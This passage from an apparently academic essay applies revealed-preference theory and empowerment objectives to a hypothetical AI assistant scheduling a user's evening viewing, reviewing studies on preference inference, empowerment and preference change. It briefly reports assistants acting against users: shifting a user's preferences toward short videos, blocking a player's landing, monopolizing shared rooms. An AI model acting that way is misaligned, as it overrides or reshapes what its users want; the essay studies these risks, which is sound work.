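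An agent can use both a person's instructions and the record of her choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries in tests, Claude followed the instructions in 67 percent of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49 percent. The same instructions and record could therefore lead to different decisions depending on which company's model a person used. *From Weights to Words* (2026) proposes combining the sources by having a language model explain in plain language what a person's choices seem to show and letting her correct the explanation. Two experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies, found that such explanations could improve what a system learned about preferences. A correction gives the system new evidence, but someone still has to decide whether it should outweigh the choices.

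Ellis and Huang's experiment counts an agent as successful when it chooses what the person later chose. This is a reasonable test of communication, and it avoids a dispute about what she ought to want, but it treats all her later choices as correct. Suppose she writes "always take the higher average payment", then misjudges a difficult pair and takes the lower one. An agent that follows her instructions is marked wrong, although it did what she asked and probably what she would have wanted on reflection, while an agent that has learned to predict her mistakes is marked right. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, most people wanted to follow a rule against choosing lotteries with worse chances of winning, but many broke it. An agent trained on their choices would score higher on this test if it broke the rule too.

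Ellis and Huang recognize that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her statements and choices diverge, for example because of impatience. Their lotteries avoid the hardest version of this problem, since everyone in the experiment presumably wanted more money. Joe's choice between dishes allows no similar assumption. An agent that knew where each dish was displayed could predict his lunch every day, but it would have no grounds for ordering him one dish rather than the other when there was no display.

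## Applying the standards to an AI assistant, 2020–2026

Suppose Dana has an AI assistant that plays something on her television at nine every evening. On some days it asks her in the morning what she wants that night, and on others it asks her at nine. The options are always a lecture from a course she is taking and a stream of short videos. After 50 days, the assistant has this log.

| When she chose | Lecture | Short videos | Total |
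|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Evening | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| All choices | 21 | 29 | 50 |

As with Joe's cake and fruit, which option is chosen more often overall depends on how often each context comes up. If the assistant had asked on 30 mornings and 20 evenings, and Dana had chosen in the same proportions in each context, she would have chosen the lecture 29 times out of 50.

### Four readings of the log

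P* doesn't rank the lecture and the videos, because Dana has chosen each when the other was available. It still doesn't rank them if the assistant counts only her morning choices, since she picked the videos on two mornings.

To recover a true preference, the assistant's designers have to decide which context distorts her choices. They would conclude that she prefers the lecture if they regard the evenings as lapses of self-control, or the videos if they think she is too optimistic in the morning about how much energy she will have. The log fits both explanations, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect. Goldin and Reck's method doesn't help either, because if we treat her days as Goldin and Reck treat people, the result is a tie: she would choose the lecture at any hour on 10 percent of days and the videos at any hour on another 10 percent.

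Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment*, as Kolmar does, that economists need an outside value judgment to decide which choices to exclude. A record of choices also mixes people's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. They propose "thick" models of value, which include people's reasons for wanting things and how one value supports another. If Dana is taking the course to change careers and watches the videos to wind down after work, an assistant that knew this could suggest lectures on Saturdays and rest on weeknights. Edelman and colleagues accept that such models are still mostly theoretical. Dana might also give different reasons in the morning and the evening.

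Under Sugden's opportunity criterion, she should still be able to choose either option at nine, whatever she said that morning. The criterion gives the assistant no reason to list either one first.

Under the capability approach, the assistant should find out what Dana can do with each option. If she comes home too tired to follow an hour of lecture, her evening choices are weak evidence of how much she values the course. The assistant could offer the lecture in 15-minute parts or at lunchtime. If she could follow it easily and would still rather watch the videos, the assistant should leave that choice to her.

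### Stray choices and missing menus

Dana's two morning exceptions may have been slips. Under P*, a slip counts like any other choice, so one slip can remove a ranking. Suppose she wanted the lecture every morning but pressed the wrong button 5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one slip would be 64 percent in 20 choices and 92 percent in 50. P* is therefore likely to contain fewer rankings as the log grows, although more data ought to make the assistant more confident.

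Designers could allow for noise by ranking x above y if, when both were available and Dana took one of them, she took y at most 10 percent of the time. This rule would rank the lecture above the videos based on her morning choices, and the reverse based on her evening choices. If the rule has to hold in each context separately, the assistant still has no overall ranking.

Applying the rule to the pooled log would be a mistake. Suppose the log had 300 evening choices in the same proportions and still only 20 morning ones. Dana would have chosen the lecture 48 times out of 320, or 15 percent. With a tolerance of 15 percent, the assistant would rank the videos first and dismiss nearly everything she chose in the morning as noise.

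The log doesn't show what the right tolerance is. If Dana was ill on those two mornings and wanted something undemanding, those choices weren't slips. With any tolerance, P* can also overrule some of her choices, which it was designed never to do.

P* can also contain a cycle if the log lacks some menus. Bernheim and Rangel's guarantee against cycles requires choices from every finite menu, and ten programs can form 1,013 menus of two or more. Fifty choices cover less than 5 percent of these menus. Suppose the assistant adds a podcast and offers Dana only pairs. She takes the lecture over the podcast, the podcast over the videos, and the videos over the lecture. Her choices now form a cycle, as the diner's did in Example 1 once we removed the last menu.

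The assistant can break the cycle by offering all three together, since any choice Dana makes will remove one of the rankings. But if the assistant pools menus and allows for noise, it may dismiss a single answer as a slip, so it might have to offer all three several times. It can't do this for a thousand menus. Edelman and colleagues point out that deciding which few comparisons to ask about already requires some theory of what people value.

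### Helping without inferring a goal

Some researchers have tried to build assistants that don't need to know what a person wants. They train the assistant to increase her empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect later states of the world. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. If each sequence of actions always leads to the same state, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. For example, if she can walk into any of four rooms, she has 2 bits of empowerment. Opening a door to a fifth room raises this to about 2.3 bits. Adding a second door to a room she can already enter doesn't change her empowerment.

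When results are uncertain, her empowerment in state s is

E(s) = the maximum of I(A; S | s)

where A is her next sequence of actions and S is the state that follows it. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing her actions would help to predict that state. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions, including ways she never would.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added this quantity to an assistant's reward. In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which space the person wanted to reach. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements, in 100 trials with random goals.

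| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Considers two goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Considers two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Considers every space a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the space the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further information. The empowerment assistant was slower but never trapped anyone. Inferring the goal worked better when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one.

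In a second test, 20 people played a video game in which they tried to land a spacecraft with an assistant sharing the controls. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so Du and colleagues instead used the variation in where the craft ended up after random moves. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the assistant trained this way and 17 percent with an ordinary one. Players also reported more control with the trained assistant, but the difference could have been due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

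Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the method practical in more complicated settings. They replaced the maximum with the influence a person has when she acts as she usually does, which they call effective empowerment. The assistant maximizes the expected value of

I(a₀; S | s₀) + γI(a₁; S | s₁) + γ²I(a₂; S | s₂) + …

where aₜ is her action at time t, sₜ is the state at that time, S is a randomly chosen later state, and γ is a discount factor below 1. In a cooking game with a cramped kitchen, this assistant and a simulated cook scored 91 points together. The cook scored 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 39 with one that inferred rewards. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

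They also prove that, under certain assumptions, raising effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum on a person's reward, averaged over all her possible goals. The assumptions are that these goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, that she can reach every state, that she is more likely to take actions with higher rewards, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. Dana wants only a few things, so an assistant could increase the average without making any of them easier to get.

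### Empowerment in language models and shared spaces

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. When the next few lines are predictable, the programmer gains little influence over the finished program by writing them, so the assistant learns to write them and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

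To prepare the training data, a language model estimates how likely each continuation of a program is. The assistant then learns from the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, which was about 80 percent in the simulations. A language model, rather than people, wrote the programs.

Eighteen people then tried this assistant, with a much looser threshold of about 6 percent, and an ordinary one. Seventy-eight percent said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and people accepted 8.1 percent of them compared with 6.2 percent. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted. The results are encouraging, but the study was small, and Ellis and colleagues tested the method only on competitive programming problems.

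They suggest that future agents could take predictable actions automatically. Dana's log shows a danger in this. She picks the videos on 90 percent of evenings, so an agent using the 80 percent threshold would play them without asking. Each morning it would schedule the lecture with the same confidence. Asking only about unpredictable decisions makes sense for routine code, but a person can care about making a choice even when it is predictable.

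An assistant that empowers one person can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and leaves her team with nowhere to meet. They simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. In 27 to 96 percent of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the assistant's objective made a large difference even in the same layout.

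If Dana shares her television, her assistant could keep both of her options open by reserving it every evening. Sugden's criterion wouldn't support this if her housemate already had a right to use it. Dana would have to offer the housemate something in exchange.

### How empowerment differs from opportunity and capability

Empowerment resembles Sugden's criterion because neither requires anyone to decide what Dana really prefers. The original measure also counts options she never uses. If she can put either the lecture or the videos on the screen at nine, she has 1 bit of empowerment, however often she picks each one.

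Effective empowerment, by contrast, depends on how often she chooses each option. Applied to a single evening's choice, it gives her only 0.47 bits because she picks the videos 90 percent of the time. She would have 1 bit if she picked each option half the time, so the assistant could raise its score by making her less decided. If she always picked the videos, she would have 0 bits, and the assistant could remove the lecture without lowering its score, though Sugden and Sen would both count the removal as a loss.

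Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that draws on Sen's work. For each possible goal, the assistant estimates the probability C that the person would reach it if she had that goal, given how she actually behaves, with a discount for delay. Her power is

log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

with one term for each goal. They consider squaring the probabilities a natural choice, and it favors goals she can reliably reach. Two goals that she is sure to reach give her 1 bit, while four goals that she has an even chance of reaching give her none.

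Suppose Dana's two possible goals are to understand the lecture and to enjoy the videos. At nine she would understand the lecture 20 percent of the time but always enjoy the videos. Leaving out the discount, her power is 0.06 bits. If captions and shorter parts let her follow the lecture 90 percent of the time, her power rises to 0.86 bits. A measure that counted only what she could put on the screen would not change.

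This is close to Sen's idea of capability, but Sen would also ask which goals Dana has reason to value. Heitzig and Potham give every possible goal equal weight, partly because they think people's fundamental capabilities are hard to list. Their measure therefore depends on how designers divide up the goals. If the designers count ten channels of similar videos as ten goals, protecting those channels adds much more to Dana's power than making the lecture easier to follow. Fumagalli made the same kind of objection to measuring opportunity by counting options.

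Under Heitzig and Potham's approach, the assistant does not have to infer Dana's reward or guess her current goal, but it still needs a model of what she would do if she had each goal. Finding that model is the other half of the identification problem. We can't tell from her log whether she would still put on the videos at nine if she wanted to finish the course, because we don't know whether finishing it was her goal on those evenings.

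Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power so that one person's gain counts for more when that person has little power. In a simple version of their formula, the total is –log₂(2^–I₁ + 2^–I₂), where I₁ and I₂ are the two people's power. If Dana and her housemate each have 2 bits, the total is 1. If the assistant gives Dana 3 bits and leaves her housemate with 1, the total falls to 0.68. This discourages the assistant from monopolizing the television, but it requires comparisons between people, which Sugden's criterion avoids.

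### When more options do not help

People often pursue a goal that closes off other options. Du and colleagues tested an assistant in a game where the player's goal was to land a spacecraft. They found that if they gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because landing would have limited where the craft could go next.

Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices about where to go on vacation, but an assistant should not discourage them for that reason. Sugden would leave the decision to them, since he values their opportunity to have a child and does not ask them to keep as many options open as possible. A capability theorist could add that many people have reason to value being a parent.

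Dana's case is harder if she asks her assistant one morning to block the videos until ten that night. Blocking them would reduce her immediate empowerment at nine from 1 bit to 0, so an assistant that considered only that evening would refuse. One that looked a year ahead might agree, because finishing the course could open up new jobs. The assistant's decision depends on how far ahead its designers tell it to look and how much they discount later options.

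Sugden's criterion counts against a block Dana cannot remove, as it does against other ways of binding oneself. The capability approach could support the block if it made her more able to finish the course, but someone would have to weigh that against her freedom to change her mind. A block she could remove at nine by confirming twice would be less controversial but might not work.

These examples suggest that empowerment is most useful when an assistant doesn't know what someone wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives it this limited role, proposing that the assistant focus more on keeping a person's options open the less certain it is of her preferences. Once Dana has clearly said that she wants to land the spacecraft, the assistant should help her land.

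### When the assistant changes what a person wants

The assistant can change Dana's preferences as well as observe them. Suppose it starts listing the videos first and finding ones she enjoys more. Six months later, she picks the lecture on 2 mornings out of 20, and still on 3 evenings out of 30. Her morning and evening choices now agree, and this might count as progress if the assistant's goal were a clear ranking.

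| Standard or measure | Result after six months |
|---|---|
| P*, using only recent choices and a 10% tolerance | The videos rank above the lecture |
| P*, using all her choices | No ranking |
| True preferences | A problem only if designers attribute the change to an error |
| Opportunity | No loss while she can still get both |
| Capability | A loss if she has become less able to follow a lecture |
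| Effective empowerment of each choice | 0.47 bits, the same as at the start |

P* alone can't show that the assistant caused the change. The same shift could have happened because Dana finished the useful part of the course. By design, Sugden's criterion doesn't detect the change, because he values people's opportunity to act on their preferences wherever those came from. If the assistant buried the lecture too deeply for her to find, the case would be like the hidden energy tariff.

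The capability standard covers part of the problem. If months of short videos have left Dana unable to concentrate for an hour, she has lost an ability, even if she doesn't miss it. If she can still follow a lecture but has lost interest, her capability is unchanged. The process aspect of freedom, in Sen's sense, would still give us a reason to ask how she lost interest.

Kanwal and Tran account for the change by modeling Dana's preferences and beliefs as part of the situation that the assistant affects. They divide her preferences into layers that can conflict: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values. They propose that an assistant pursuing her well-being should not create lasting conflict between these layers, increase her factual errors, produce results she later regrets or change her preferences too much.

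Designers measure the assistant's influence by comparing a user's expected preferences at each time with those she would have had under a reference arrangement, such as very little intervention. They limit both the difference at any one time and the total of the differences over the period. Suppose the probability that she picks the lecture in the morning would have stayed at 90 percent, but with the assistant it falls to 80, 70 and 60 percent over three months. The differences are 10, 20 and 30 points, for a total of 60. If the limit at any one time were 20 points, the assistant would exceed it in the third month.

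Kanwal and Tran intend the limit that applies at any one time to control how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences have moved from the reference. A sudden 20-point shift in the first month would pass, while a gradual shift of 10 points a month would eventually exceed the limit. The total also keeps growing for as long as a difference lasts, even if Dana welcomes the change. Designers who want to limit speed would have to compare each month's difference with the previous month's.

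They also have to choose the reference. For a tutoring program, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing its influence with that of a human tutor, because good teaching is supposed to change what students want. They accept that a comparison with no intervention would be unsuitable for someone already addicted, because it would protect the addiction. Their proposal makes these judgments explicit but does not settle them, and they have not yet tested it.

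Kanwal and Tran's test for regret relies on Dana's preferences at the end of the period, so an assistant that had made her love the videos would pass easily. Fabian and Dold found the same weakness in asking people whether they approve of a nudge. Limiting how much her preferences can change, as well as checking for regret, makes it harder for an assistant to pass this way.

Kanwal and Tran discuss a stricter rule that Micah Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Under this rule, an assistant may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always meets this test, so an assistant that follows the rule may often do nothing. If Dana's morning and evening preferences both count, the assistant can't move her toward the option she prefers at one time of day, because the change would be worse than doing nothing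 according to her preferences at the other.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) presents what it describes as the first large-scale evidence that real conversations with AI assistants have a meaningful potential to disempower people. It warns that developers may be inadvertently encouraging this by training assistants for short-term satisfaction, and suggests that assistants check in with users periodically. A check-in would help Dana more if it showed her the old log next to the new one, so she could see how her choices had changed.

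### Choosing for a person or arranging her options

An assistant that chooses for Dana has to play one thing at nine. P* and the opportunity criterion give it no basis for choosing what to play, so it needs an instruction from her or a designer's judgment about which of her choices to follow. An assistant that only arranges her options can leave the decision to her, but it still has to put something first. Its position is the same as the cafeteria director's, except that it can arrange the options differently for every customer and change the arrangement every day.

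The two roles also produce different evidence. If the assistant chooses for Dana and she never objects, it learns little about what she would have picked. If it arranges her options instead, it sees what she picks, but the arrangement may have influenced her. Randomizing the order would help separate its effect from her response to the options themselves, but would not show whether her morning or evening choices should count.

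A user who lets an assistant choose for her may also want to know whether its ranking matches her own. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, study this problem for an assistant that can misinterpret a menu. For example, when asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization, it might recommend one from a political science journal. They find the condition under which a stable ranking, together with such misinterpretations, could explain all its recommendations. But several rankings may fit the same recommendations, so every recommendation could match what the user wants even though the assistant's ranking differs from hers.

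The test requires a recommendation from every possible menu. If there were only a few options, developers could collect these from an assistant, but nobody could ask Dana to make thousands of choices. Developers can therefore test an assistant's consistency more thoroughly than hers. Even a perfectly consistent assistant would need a reason to follow one of her conflicting choices over another.

When Dana asks for the lecture in the morning, the assistant could queue it and let her switch to the videos at nine with one button. This would respect her plan and leave her free to choose in the evening. If she usually switched, the assistant would learn that she wanted the videos enough to press a button. If she usually kept the lecture, she might be glad of the help or might just not bother to press the button, so the assistant would have to ask her which.
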